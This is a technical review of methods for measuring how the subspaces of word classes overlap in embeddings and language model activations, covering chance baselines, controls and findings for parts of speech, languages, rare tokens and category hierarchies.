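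Very small and very large values of k are both misleading. Suppose class A has a variance of 3 along the first axis and 2 along the second, while class B has 2 and 3. The overlap is 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2. When k equals the number of dimensions in the space, the overlap is always 1. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* reports that results from recordings of neurons are also sensitive to k at the extremes but stable in between. Reporting the overlap for a range of k shows whether a finding depends on the choice of k.

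### Computing overlap and containment

Let the columns of a matrix U be the directions kept for class A, and those of V the directions kept for class B. The singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles θ₁, …, θₘ, where m is the number of directions in the smaller subspace. The overlap is

overlap(A, B) = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₘ) / m

which is also the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV divided by m.

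For containment, let x stand for the vectors of class B and μ for their average. Then

containment of B in A = Σ‖Uᵀ(x − μ)‖² / Σ‖x − μ‖²

The denominator is the total variation of B, and the numerator is the part of it inside A's subspace.

Suppose class A varies equally along the first two axes, e₁ and e₂, and class B varies only along (e₁ + e₃)/√2. B's line makes a 45° angle with A's plane, so the overlap is cos² 45° = 1/2. A's plane also captures half of B's variation. B's line captures only a quarter of A's variation, because it captures half of the variation along e₁ and none along e₂.

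Containment also depends on how a class's variation is distributed. If A's variance were nine times larger along e₁ than along e₂, B's line would contain 45 percent of A's total variance. If the ratio were reversed, the line would contain 5 percent. The overlap would be 1/2 in both cases.

The difference between a half and a quarter in the example arises only because a line has fewer dimensions than a plane, not because B lies inside A more than A lies inside B. Neuroscientists correct for this with the *alignment index*, which divides the contained variation by the most that any subspace with the same number of dimensions could contain. *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex* (Elsayed, Lara and colleagues, 2016) used it to compare the activity of monkeys' neurons before and during a reaching movement. No line can contain more than half of A's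 variation, so the quarter contained in B's line gives an index of 1/2. The index for B in A's plane is also 1/2.

Published figures are not always comparable, because researchers summarise the angles differently. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) averages the cosines without squaring them, so an angle of 45 degrees gives 0.71 instead of 0.5.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

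A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains, on average, k/d of the variation of any unrelated class. The squares of a unit vector's components along d perpendicular axes add up to 1. If the axes are randomly oriented, each square has the same average, 1/d. Any k of these axes span a random k-dimensional subspace, which therefore contains k/d of the vector's squared length on average. This holds for every direction in which a class varies, and so for its total variation.

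In a 300-dimensional space, a large class with 100 directions contains a third of any unrelated class by chance, while a small class with 20 directions contains a fifteenth. The measured overlap will therefore be five times as large for the small class inside the large one as for the large class inside the small one, even when the two are unrelated.

Overlap has this problem too, even though it is symmetric. The squared cosines of the principal angles between two random subspaces add up to about k₁k₂/d, where k₁ and k₂ are the subspaces' dimensions. Dividing this sum by the smaller dimension gives the larger dimension divided by d. The chance overlap of the two classes above is therefore about a third, whatever the dimension of the smaller one. If the noun subspace has more dimensions than the numeral subspace, other classes will tend to overlap more with the nouns by chance.

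The overlap expected by chance can depend heavily on which subspace is measured inside the other. In Houghton and colleagues' work, the average difference between nouns and verbs is a single direction, while the differences among their 78 test words can span 77 dimensions. In a model with 768 dimensions, the word subspace would contain 10 percent of the noun–verb direction by chance, but that direction would contain only 0.13 percent of the variation among words. They report only how much of the word variation lies in the noun–verb direction, because chance alone would make the other figure high.

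When k is small and d is large, random subspaces have almost no overlap. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) gives an average angle of about 88.7 degrees between random low-dimensional subspaces in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. Angles near 90 degrees are poor evidence for the atomic answer in a large model, since they would also appear between subspaces that training never separated.

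A baseline close to zero is also easy to exceed, so comparing a class with other classes can be more informative than comparing it with chance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares four-dimensional subspaces fitted to text from four domains, such as medicine and code, in a model with 5,120 dimensions. Subspaces for persona overlapped by 0.513 across domains, about 657 times the chance level. But those for topic overlapped by 0.455 and those for style by 0.801, so exceeding chance did not distinguish persona from the other two. In a test that shuffled labels, persona was shared significantly more than topic but not more than style.

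### When some directions dominate

The k/d rule assumes that vectors are equally likely to vary in every direction. Real embeddings and activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and unrelated classes tend to share the dominant ones. For two random vectors with the same covariance as the data, the average squared cosine is roughly 1/P instead of 1/d. P is the *participation ratio*,

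P = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

where the λ's are the variances along the principal directions. It equals d when all the variances are equal and approaches 1 when one direction dominates.

Reblitz-Richardson measured a participation ratio of 14.7 at the last position before OLMo-3 begins its answer, so a three-dimensional subspace should hold about a fifth of a random vector's squared length there. The measure failed at this position. Directions for moral concepts scored only 0.40 to 0.47 against a subspace fitted to other moral concepts, while 5 percent of random directions scored above 0.557. If directions known to belong to a subspace do no better than random ones, a low score can't show that another direction lies outside it.

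A stricter baseline draws random subspaces from the covariance of the data. Elsayed and colleagues found that the neural activity for preparing a movement and for making it lay in subspaces closer to orthogonal than this baseline predicts. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* describes a simple version, which combines the two sets of vectors, draws 1,000 ten-dimensional subspaces from their joint covariance, and counts how many have a lower alignment index than the one observed.

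The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, the top six directions of models from different families overlapped by 0.698. That looks enormous against the baseline of 0.025 obtained by shuffling the words. But a baseline that kept the size of each word's displacement and randomised only its direction gave 0.636, leaving an excess of about 0.06. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) treats an overlap near 1 between the subspaces for a model's correct and wrong answers as profound shared structure, because random subspaces would barely overlap. A few dominant directions common to everything the model writes might produce the same result.

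However, a baseline matched to the data can hide overlap between classes. If many classes are built from the same directions, those directions will have high variance across the vocabulary, and random subspaces drawn from the vocabulary's covariance will include them. If the overlap between two classes exceeds k/d but not the matched baseline, they share no more than any two groups of tokens with this overall spread. They may still share a lot, so both baselines are worth reporting.

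### What goes wrong with few words

The vectors of 20 words vary in at most 19 dimensions, so 19 directions will describe those words perfectly even if their vectors are random. The same directions may describe a twenty-first word badly, so any claim that a small class fits into few dimensions needs a test on words not used to fit the subspace.

Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, measured how much a subspace depends on the choice of words. They studied the text encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4. The encoder turns a word or phrase into a vector of 768 numbers. They had 30 terms for each of seven unsafe categories, such as hate and violence, and 30 for each harmless category, such as food. For each category, they drew two separate samples of terms, fitted a centred subspace to each sample, and measured the overlap between the two subspaces. They repeated this 100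 times for every sample size.

| Terms in each sample | Overlap, unsafe categories | Overlap, harmless categories |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.342 | 0.372 |
| 10 | 0.563 | 0.618 |
| 20 | 0.646 | 0.728 |

If the subspaces are reliable, two samples of words from the same class should have an overlap of 1. With five words per sample, the overlap was only about 0.33. An overlap of 0.3 between two five-word classes therefore doesn't show that their subspaces are mostly different, because two samples from a single class might score no higher.

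Even these figures may be too high. Park and colleagues do not explain how they drew two samples of 20 from 30 terms. The samples could not have been separate, and if they had at least ten terms in common, this would have raised the overlap. The lists also contain near-repeats, such as "laundering" and "money laundering", or "trafficking" and "human trafficking". When the two terms in such a pair go into different samples, the subspaces will resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with the category.

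Overlap between different categories was much lower, averaging 0.028 for unsafe categories and 0.021 for harmless ones. The subspaces had 4 to 12 dimensions, for which chance is about 0.01. Groups of dog breeds, which are closely related, overlapped by 0.076. Samples of the same category overlapped far more than this, so unreliable fitting alone can't explain the low figures. In this encoder, the categories seem to vary mostly in different directions.

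Park and colleagues also used effective rank to estimate how many directions a category needs. It was about 22 for single unsafe categories and 187 for all seven together, which they take as a sign that unsafe content is too varied for a small subspace. But effective rank can't exceed 29 for the 30 terms in a category, or 209 for all 210 terms. The estimates are so close to these limits that longer lists of terms would probably have given higher estimates.

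### Controls

Using the same number of tokens from each class, and the same k, removes the most obvious advantage of large classes. When Xue and colleagues counted the dimensions that different parts of speech need, they drew equal samples from a single frequency range and left out classes with fewer than 300 words in that range. Repeating the draw many times shows how much the result depends on which words are drawn. If small classes still lie inside large ones, the number of tokens can't explain it, though frequency and breadth of meaning still could.

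**Split halves** show how high the overlap could be. The researcher divides a class at random, fits a subspace to each half, and measures how much the two subspaces overlap. Even for parts of speech with thousands of words, Xue and colleagues found values of only 0.55 to 0.65, so an overlap of 0.5 between two parts of speech would be high. Suppose chance is 0.33, split halves overlap by 0.60, and two classes overlap by 0.45. The classes are a little under halfway from unrelated to indistinguishable. The overlap between classes should also be measured on half of each, because smaller samples give noisier subspaces. Variants of a word, such as "dog" and "dogs", should go into the same half.

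Bootstrapping is a less strict test of stability. It draws each new sample from the full list with replacement, so some words appear more than once and others not at all. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) uses it to show that subspaces for different model behaviours are far more stable than random ones. But any two bootstrap samples share about 40 percent of the original words, so their subspaces are more alike than those from separate halves.

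Noise always adds to the squared length of an average, so small effects look larger than they are. To correct for this in activations, Houghton and colleagues split the occurrences of each word into two halves, instead of splitting the words. They estimate an effect separately from each half and take the dot product of the two estimates. Both estimates contain the real effect, but their noise is independent and cancels on average. They tested this on simulated data in which the variance between contexts was 50 times the variance between words and classes. An effect that made up 20 percent of the total was estimated at 20.2 percent.

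**Shuffled labels** show how much overlap to expect if the class boundary has no effect. The researcher pools the members of both classes, reassigns them at random to groups of the original sizes, and repeats the analysis. Each class's average should be subtracted from its members before shuffling, because otherwise the difference between the averages adds variation along the same direction to both shuffled groups and raises their overlap. If the real classes overlap clearly less than the shuffled ones, their subspaces differ. The comparison with random subspaces complements this test because it can show that two class subspaces are more alike than unrelated subspaces.

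**Matching frequency** matters because rare words can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to their class. Quigley divides a vocabulary of 100,000 words into ten frequency bands and draws the same number from each. Another option is to shuffle labels only within each band, so that each shuffled class keeps the frequencies of the real one. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) reports results for shuffles across all labels and within groups, alongside the value expected for random subspaces.

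A more thorough control is to retrain the embeddings on shuffled text, where each word keeps its frequency but loses its usual neighbours. Quigley did this with two training methods. In embeddings trained on normal text, the vectors around each word varied in unusually few dimensions, and at most 13 percent of this effect remained after shuffling. Nearby words also had an excess of shared neighbours, and with one of the methods, 91 percent of that excess remained. Frequency alone can therefore reproduce some kinds of structure but not others. Quigley didn't measure the overlap between class subspaces, which would need its own test.

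Finally, the whole procedure should be tested on artificial vectors with a known overlap. Houghton and colleagues placed part of a single direction inside another subspace, and their test detected the overlap in 9 percent of runs with 8 dimensions and 89 percent with 2,048. Failing to find an overlap in a space with few dimensions may therefore mean only that the test was too weak.

| Symptom | Possible cause | Check |
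|---|---|---|
| Small classes lie inside large ones, but not the reverse | The large classes have more directions | Compare with k/d, then repeat with equal samples and equal k |
| Nearly all classes overlap strongly | A dominant coordinate or a shared average | Centre each class, rescale the coordinates, and draw random subspaces from the data's covariance |
| Overlap is near 1, but a classifier separates the classes | The classes differ only in their averages | Report the distance between the averages |
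| Overlap is near 0 in a large model | Unrelated subspaces are almost orthogonal anyway | Compare with split halves and with related classes |
| A few directions describe a small class perfectly | n centred vectors span at most n − 1 dimensions | Measure containment for words left out of the fit |
| The result changes when the words change | Too few words, or weights that favour a few | Use split halves and calculate the effective sample size |
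| The result changes with k | The classes share directions but rank them differently | Report a range of k |
| Rare classes overlap mainly with each other | Rare words have similar vectors | Match frequencies and shuffle labels within bands |
| Split halves overlap no more than random subspaces | The measure can't detect structure in these vectors | Use more words, another layer or another position |

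## What measurements show for parts of speech, languages and rare words

The Wikipedia vectors of Xue and colleagues give the most direct evidence on parts of speech. Two random halves of a class always overlapped more with each other than the class did with any other class, so each part of speech has some directions of its own. But most classes also overlapped more with their closest neighbour than unrelated subspaces would. Evidence from language models is less direct and concerns languages and rare words more than parts of speech.

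### Six parts of speech in 300 dimensions

Xue and colleagues labelled every word in the November 2025 English Wikipedia with its part of speech, reduced words to their dictionary forms and removed common prepositions, which left 2.46 billion tokens. They used this text to train word2vec, which learns a vector for each word by using it to predict nearby words. They repeated the training with three random seeds, and with contexts of one or five words on each side.

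They then kept the top 100 directions of each class, weighting words by frequency. On average, different classes overlapped by 0.224 to 0.503, compared with 1/3 expected by chance. Random halves of the same class overlapped by 0.548 to 0.649. The margin in the table is the gap between a class's split-half overlap and its overlap with the closest other class. The last column gives the values consistent with the margins and these two ranges.

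| Class | Distinct words | Occurrences | Margin | Overlap with closest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbs | 16,166 | 73 million | 0.065 to 0.088 | 0.46 to 0.50 |
| Verbs | 52,459 | 402 million | 0.065 to 0.088 | 0.46 to 0.50 |
| Other words | 52,544 | 710 million | 0.14 | 0.41 to 0.50 |
| Adjectives | 114,555 | 197 million | 0.065 to 0.088 | 0.46 to 0.50 |
| Nouns | about 326,000 | about 570 million | 0.12 | 0.43 to 0.50 |
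| Proper nouns | about 1,495,000 | about 500 million | about 0.35 | 0.22 to 0.30 |

Proper nouns are by far the most separate class. Their overlap with even the closest other class is no more than about 0.30, which is less than two random subspaces would share, though a fully atomic representation would have zero overlap.

The other five classes overlap their closest class by more than chance. Verbs, adjectives and adverbs are closest to one another, and the closest pair has an overlap of 0.503, about 70 percent of the way from chance to the overlap between two halves of one class. Some of this excess may come from directions that dominate the whole vocabulary rather than from grammar. Those directions can't explain the lower overlap of proper nouns, because they would raise it.

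Two halves of a class with tens of thousands of words share surprisingly little, and frequency weighting is a likely reason. If frequencies fell as 1/rank, a class of 52,000 words would have an effective sample size of about 80, fewer than the 100 directions kept, so each half's subspace would depend heavily on which common words happened to fall into it. The halves are also smaller than the full classes that Xue and colleagues compared with each other, so the margins probably understate how distinct the classes are.

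Xue and colleagues also tested whether a class is better described by its own directions than by directions fitted to the whole vocabulary. They reduced each vector to 100 directions and measured how well the similarity of two verbs matched human ratings. With the one-word context, the correlation was 0.339 for the verbs' own directions and 0.289 for the shared ones, compared with 0.371 for the full vectors. For nouns, most of the advantage disappeared without frequency weighting, leaving correlations of 0.412 for their own directions and 0.406 for the shared ones.

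This result does little to distinguish the atomic answer from the compositional one. The main directions fitted to verbs will always capture at least as much of the verbs' variation as the same number of directions fitted to all tokens, even if verbs share all their directions with other classes. In Thorpe's compositional code, for example, red things vary only in shape, so the directions fitted to them capture only shape, but blue things vary along those same directions.

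### Whether smaller classes overlap more

With proper nouns excluded, the table shows little sign that small classes are less separate. Proper nouns, the largest class by distinct words, have the largest margin, and adverbs, the smallest class, have one of the smallest. But there are almost exactly as many verbs as other words, and the margin of the other words is about twice as large.

The pattern is clearer when class size is measured by occurrences in text. The three least frequent classes (adverbs, adjectives and verbs) have the three smallest margins. If margins were unrelated to frequency, this would still happen one time in 20, and trying several measures of size makes it more likely that such a pattern will turn up by chance.

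Margins are also a poor measure of overlap, because they depend on how reliably the researcher can fit each class. A class whose halves give different fits has a small margin even if it overlaps others no more than usual. In the last column, the five classes other than proper nouns lie between 0.41 and 0.50, with ranges too wide to rank them.

Even exact overlaps for every pair of the six classes would not establish whether class size affects overlap. The classes form 15 pairs, but each class appears in five of them, so one unusual class can create a trend. Class size is also confounded with grammar here. English forms many adverbs from adjectives, as in "quick" and "quickly", which is reason enough for those classes to be close. Proper nouns name particular people and places, and in an encyclopedia they appear in distinct contexts. The data cannot separate these explanations from an effect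 of size.

Overlap is also symmetric, so it can't show whether the adverbs' subspace lies inside the adjectives' or the reverse. Showing that would require measuring how much of each class's subspace lies inside the other's, across dozens of classes whose sizes vary independently of their grammar.

### How many directions each class needs

A class that varies along few directions might fit inside another class's subspace, however many words it contains. For the one-word context, the table shows how many directions hold 90 percent of the variation in Xue and colleagues' equal samples from each frequency range.

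| Class | Seen at least 100,000 times | Seen 10,000 to 100,000 times | Seen 1,000 to 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 134 | 133 | 182 |
| Proper nouns | 130 | 134 | 187 |
| Adjectives | 124 | 126 | 180 |
| Verbs | 112 | 121 | 179 |
| Adverbs | too few words | 109 | 172 |
| Other words | 55 | 61 | 140 |

The figures are comparable only within a column, because the last column uses samples of 813 words and the first two use slightly more than 300. At the smaller sample size, completely random vectors would need about 150 directions. The nouns' 134 is not far below that, while the 55 for other words is low enough to show that their vectors are confined to fewer directions.

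Among words seen 100 to 1,000 times, every class needed 192 to 204 directions, so part of speech made little difference. This may be because word2vec has too few examples of a rare word to learn its vector well, and random error spreads each class over all directions. That error could make the classes similar in dimension even if the learned parts of their vectors are not.

The results don't support the idea that classes with few directions lie inside others. Among frequent words, the class of other words needs the fewest directions, yet it has the second-largest margin. This comparison is imperfect because Xue and colleagues kept 100 directions for every class when they measured overlap, and many of those 100 may hold little variation for the other words.

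### What verbs and nouns have in common

Matching words across classes is a more telling test. Xue and colleagues used 8,800 verb–noun pairs like "decide" and "decision". For each verb, they ranked 129,677 nouns by the cosine between the noun's vector and the verb's. They scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right noun always comes first and 1/2 if it always comes second. The full vectors scored 0.479 with the one-word context and 0.569 with the five-word context.

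Such scores would be impossible if verbs and nouns had orthogonal subspaces. Write a verb's vector as the verb average μᵥ plus a deviation dᵥ, and a noun's as μₙ plus dₙ. For vectors of length 1, the cosine is

μᵥ·μₙ + μᵥ·dₙ + dᵥ·μₙ + dᵥ·dₙ

The first term is the same for all pairs, the second depends only on the noun, and the third depends only on the verb. Only the last term can match "decide" with "decision", and it is zero when the subspaces are orthogonal. Every verb would then rank the nouns in the same order, and the score would be close to zero. The strict atomic answer is therefore wrong for verbs and nouns in these vectors.

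A researcher who studies only the top frequency-weighted directions of each class could underestimate what the classes share. When Xue and colleagues kept 100 directions fitted to the whole vocabulary, the score was 0.428 without frequency weighting and 0.401 with it. When they fitted separate directions for each class, the score was 0.395 without weighting and 0.245 with it. Separate directions alone lowered the score by 0.033 and weighting alone by 0.027, but together they lowered it by 0.183. A plausible explanation is that weighting fits each class's directions to its few most common words, so the directions kept for verbs often have no counterpart among those kept for nouns.

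### Why language models may differ

Word2vec predicts a word's neighbours directly from its vector, whereas a language model passes an embedding through many layers before predicting anything. Those layers can use the surrounding text to work out whether "run" is a noun or a verb, so there is less need for the embedding to encode its part of speech.

Xue and colleagues also prepared their text in ways that could change the overlap. They treated the noun "run" and the verb "run" as separate words, which would tend to reduce the overlap compared with a language model, where both usually share one embedding. They also reduced words to their dictionary forms, which may increase the overlap because it removes tense from verbs and plurals from nouns, and a class could well have private directions for these properties.

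The Wikipedia embeddings are also more crowded, with almost 7,000 words per dimension. Llemma-7B, a language model for mathematics, has 32,016 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, or about eight per dimension. Classes that must share directions in the Wikipedia embeddings might have room for their own in Llemma-7B's.

Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, tested whether words with the same part of speech had more similar embeddings in Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, across 339 training checkpoints. The effect appeared early. In Pythia it peaked at around 15 percent of training and then settled slightly lower, while in OLMo it kept growing. Words of one class can be close together just because the class has a distinctive average vector, so the result shows that the embeddings encode part of speech, but not whether the subspaces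 overlap.

### Languages as classes

Languages are convenient classes to test because translation changes the language but keeps most of the meaning. Languages that differ only by a fixed offset, as in the earlier example of French and Finnish, have the same class subspace. Language models have something like these offsets, but the other findings fit this simple case less neatly.

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, looked for the offsets in the vectors that Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B use to score possible next tokens. For each pair among eight European languages, they averaged the difference between the vectors of a word and its translation. They then left out one word pair at a time and checked whether its difference pointed in the same direction as the average of the others. It usually did, though less clearly for closely related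 languages such as Dutch and Swedish. The compositional answer predicts this agreement, since one direction applies to many words.

Marinov and colleagues compared the 28 directions with each other after rescaling the space so that the vocabulary varied equally in every direction. Most pairs with no language in common were nearly orthogonal, but the researchers point out that rescaled directions in a space with thousands of dimensions tend to be nearly orthogonal anyway. The exceptions are more informative because they follow relationships between languages. For instance, the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separated French text from Spanish text. Directions involving German overlapped with a direction for capital letters, presumably because German capitalises its nouns.

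These directions describe averages, but languages also differ in ways that vary from text to text. *Beyond Accuracy* measures how much of the difference between two translations of a mathematics problem lies in a ten-dimensional language subspace. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this share fell towards the middle layers and rose again near the output. On a set of grade-school problems, the lowest share was between 24 and 46 percent, depending on the model and the method used to build the subspace. On harder problems, in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 47.9 percent with 10 directions to 74.0 percent with 100, compared with 2.8 percent for 100 random directions.

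A classifier trained on what remained after removing the ten-dimensional language subspace still identified which of eleven languages a problem was in more than 99.7 percent of the time. This is unsurprising, because the removal left over half of the difference between translations in place. The ten directions therefore don't contain everything about language, but this result doesn't show whether the remaining directions that carry language information also carry content.

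In two of the four models, the top ten directions of variation in the activations, found without using language labels, held slightly more of the translation difference than the subspace built from language averages (26.5 against 24.0 percent, and 34.6 against 32.8 percent). Language may use the same directions as content, or language itself may cause much of the variation in those top ten directions, which would make them language directions found without labels.

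Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, measured how much language and concept subspaces overlap. They trained small four-layer encoders, models that turn a text into a vector, on up to 100 languages. They derived the language subspace from differences between translations of the same text, and the concept subspace from differences between texts in the same language. After adjusting for chance, they found that the two subspaces overlapped heavily in all their training conditions.

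A shortage of dimensions cannot explain this overlap. Bafna and colleagues proved that the number of extra dimensions needed for L languages grows only as log L. Their proof adds a few dimensions to a space of meanings, and these hold only an offset for each language. The offsets must be different enough to tell languages apart, but similar enough that a word stays closer to its translations than to any word with another meaning. They showed that 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages. This arrangement puts language and meaning at right angles, but the encoders did not learn it.

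However, there are two reasons to doubt that the overlap reflects a shared code for language and meaning. First, if an encoder gives a text and its translation vectors that differ in content as well as language, the language subspace will contain concept directions by mistake. The encoders had this weakness. On two of the three test sets, the closest text in any language was so rarely the translation that the scores showed no meaningful trend. Second, the adjustment for chance assumes random subspaces in a space without dominant directions, but the vectors in these encoders were all rather similar.

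They also report that the language subspace used up to 50 percent of the available dimensions as the number of languages grew, but this figure is not comparable with participation ratios computed in the usual way, from variances. They computed the ratio from singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations, and this gives much more weight to directions with little variance. For example, if one direction has a standard deviation of 10 and a hundred others have a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is about 4 when computed from variances and about 60 when computed from standard deviations.

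### Rare words keep part of their random start

Before training, a model's embeddings are random. Training changes a token's embedding only when the token occurs in the text being processed, so rare tokens receive far fewer updates. Papadimitriou and Prince tested how much of the initial arrangement remains after training. They divided the 1,000 most frequent words by frequency into ten groups of 100 and, within each group, correlated the distances between words at the start of training with those at the end. The correlation had fallen to zero only in the most frequent group. In the other groups, words that started close together by chance were still somewhat closer at the end.

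Even the less frequent words in this test rank among the top 1,000, and a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. The effect may well be larger for rare tokens. In the extreme case, a token is in the tokenizer's vocabulary but never appears in the training text, and its vector may be little more than its random starting values.

Variation left over from random initialization can make a rare class look much more independent of a large class than it is. Suppose the large class fills 400 of 4,000 dimensions, and 80 percent of what the model has learned about the rare class lies inside that subspace. If half of the rare class's variation is left over from initialization, only a tenth of that half will lie inside by chance. The measured containment is then 45 percent (half of 80 plus half of 10) instead of 80 percent.

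Frequency can also create overlap. In both models, words of similar frequency rank gradually became more similar during training, so two rare classes could come to resemble each other without sharing any meaning or grammar. Because rarity can hide overlap as well as create it, a researcher cannot correct for it by assuming that the true overlap is always higher or always lower than the measured one.

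Comparing classes of equal frequency helps, but it is hardly possible for classes such as function words ("the", "of"), which are nearly all frequent. Papadimitriou and Prince could not tell whether function words settled early because of their grammatical role or their frequency. For models with public checkpoints, such as Pythia and OLMo, a researcher can also measure how much of each class's final variation is still explained by the embeddings from the start of training. If that share is much larger for the small classes, a difference in overlap may only reflect how much training each class received.

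### How many dimensions surround a token

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) studied the neighbourhoods of individual tokens instead of predefined classes. They took each token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and counted the principal directions that hold 95 percent of their variation. In GPT2-medium, the count was 508 around "56", 577 around "police", 599 around "Nissan" and 635 around the word fragment "oit". Around random vectors, it averaged 605.

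The tokens with low counts had related neighbours. The neighbours of "56" were other numbers and those of "Nissan" were other car makers, while those of "oit" were a jumble. This suggests that some meaningful groups vary in fewer directions than the vocabulary around them. But the evidence is a small sample of tokens judged by eye, and most of the differences are slight. A neighbourhood of 1,200 tokens also includes many tokens besides car makers, so 599 is not the dimension of that class.

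Other methods give far smaller numbers. Robinson, Dey and Kushner (2025), in *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, estimated dimension in Llemma-7B from how quickly the number of tokens grows with distance from a given token. Doubling the radius multiplies the area of a circle by four in two dimensions and the volume of a sphere by eight in three, so the dimension can be worked out from the rate of growth. For most tokens they found a high dimension at short distances, which they attribute mainly to noise, and a dimension of about 5 to 10 further out.

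The two approaches can give different dimensions for the same points. Points on a circle need two principal directions, but the number of points within a short distance of any one of them grows in proportion to that distance, as it would on a line, so the second method gives a dimension of one. A strongly curved set can need hundreds of directions and still have only a few dimensions by the second method. A class subspace is flat by definition, so its number of directions is a poor guide to how many independent ways the members of the class vary.

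The dimension also varies within the embedding space. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether token embeddings form a manifold, a smooth shape with the same dimension everywhere, like the surface of a ball. They rejected this for all four models they examined (GPT2, Llemma-7B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B). They also tested a looser structure, in which the dimension may drop with distance from a token but never rise, and rejected it for every model except Pythia. Many of the tokens where they rejected these structures were word fragments or tokens that occur only at the start of a word.

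Using the same number of directions for every class will therefore fit some classes much better than others, and a class that mixes whole words with fragments may not have a single meaningful dimension. Local dimension can't show whether the atomic or the compositional answer is right, because the neighbourhoods of "56" and "Nissan" could each have few dimensions and still vary along the same directions. None of these studies compared directions between neighbourhoods.

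## When the small class is part of the large one

Every dog token is also an animal token, so comparing dogs with animals differs from comparing verbs with nouns. Some of the overlap between the dog and animal subspaces follows from algebra, whatever the model has learned.

### What set inclusion guarantees

The span of a set of vectors is every vector you can make by scaling and adding them. Any combination of dog vectors is also a combination of animal vectors, so the dogs' span lies inside the animals' span, with or without centring. But the span of animals whose names begin with "c" also lies inside the animals' span, and both would do so even if all the vectors were random.

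The guarantee disappears when a researcher keeps only the top k directions. If dogs make up a share p of the animal tokens, the covariance matrix of the animals is

C(animals) = p·C(dogs) + (1 − p)·C(others) + p(1 − p)·δδᵀ

where δ is the difference between the average dog and the average other animal. With p = 0.02, only a fiftieth of the dogs' variance counts towards the total.

Suppose the dogs vary along a single direction with variance 4, and the other animals vary along fifty other directions with variance 0.5 each. Among all animals, the variance is 0.08 along the dogs' direction and 0.49 along each of the fifty. If δ has length 6 and is at right angles to all of these, it adds a direction with variance 0.71, the largest. The dogs' direction then ranks last of 52, so containment of the dogs is 0 for every k up to 51 and 1 for k = 52. The top directions include the one that separates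 dogs from other animals but not the one along which dogs differ from each other.

High containment at a small k is therefore informative, because it means that dogs differ from one another in the same main ways as animals in general. Fitting the animal subspace only to the other animals makes the test cleaner, because the dogs can't influence it. A random group of animals is a useful comparison, because its expected containment is the share of the animals' variance that lies in the top k directions.

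Work by Nava and Wyart also gives a reason to expect broad distinctions to fill the top directions. They used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy from general to specific, and found that words closer together in the hierarchy occur near each other more often in Wikipedia, with an excess that falls roughly exponentially with distance. For regular trees that follow such a rule exactly, they proved that the directions separating broad branches hold more variation than those separating finer ones. For example, in a tree of seven words with "organism" at the top and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom, the split between plants and animals has a strength of 2.71 at the decay rate they fitted, and the split between bird and fish has a strength of 1.80.

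In tests on up to 5,000 fifteen-word trees for each starting word, both word2vec-style vectors and the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens matched this prediction better than shuffled vectors did. A subspace fitted to a broad class will therefore tend to lose the differences within its narrow subclasses first.

### A vector for each category

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more specific geometry, also for the vectors that score next tokens. In this theory, each category has a vector. Adding the "animal" vector to the model's final activation should make animal tokens more likely without changing the odds between "dog" and "sparrow". A token's score is the dot product of its vector with the activation, so every animal token must have the same dot product with the animal vector.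 With a suitable choice of origin, every other token has a dot product of zero with it.

The step from a broad category to a narrower one, such as from "animal" to "mammal", is therefore at right angles to the broad category's vector. Otherwise, adding the animal vector would change the odds between mammals and other animals. The vectors for a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, are the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides. These four form a tetrahedron whose edges are at right angles to the animal vector.

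These right angles depend on the choice of inner product. Transforming all the token vectors by an invertible matrix, and the activations by its inverse transpose, leaves every score unchanged but alters the angles between tokens. The model's behaviour therefore doesn't single out the ordinary angles. Park and colleagues want an inner product that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary freely, like the language of a word and the sex of the person it refers to. They call this the causal inner product and estimate it by whitening, which rescales the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in all directions:

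g(y) = C^(−1/2) (γ(y) − μ)

Here γ(y) is the vector of token y, and μ and C are the average and covariance of the whole vocabulary. The causal inner product is the ordinary dot product after this whitening step, so for two directions a and b in the original space it equals aᵀC⁻¹b. If the vocabulary has variance 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.8. Whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles.

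To see what the theory implies for class subspaces, suppose six tokens from a large vocabulary have these whitened vectors:

| Token | Vector | Token | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 2, 0) | dogs | (2, 2, 1) |
| sparrow | (2, −2, 0) | sparrows | (2, −2, 1) |
| rose | (0, 0, 0) | roses | (0, 0, 1) |

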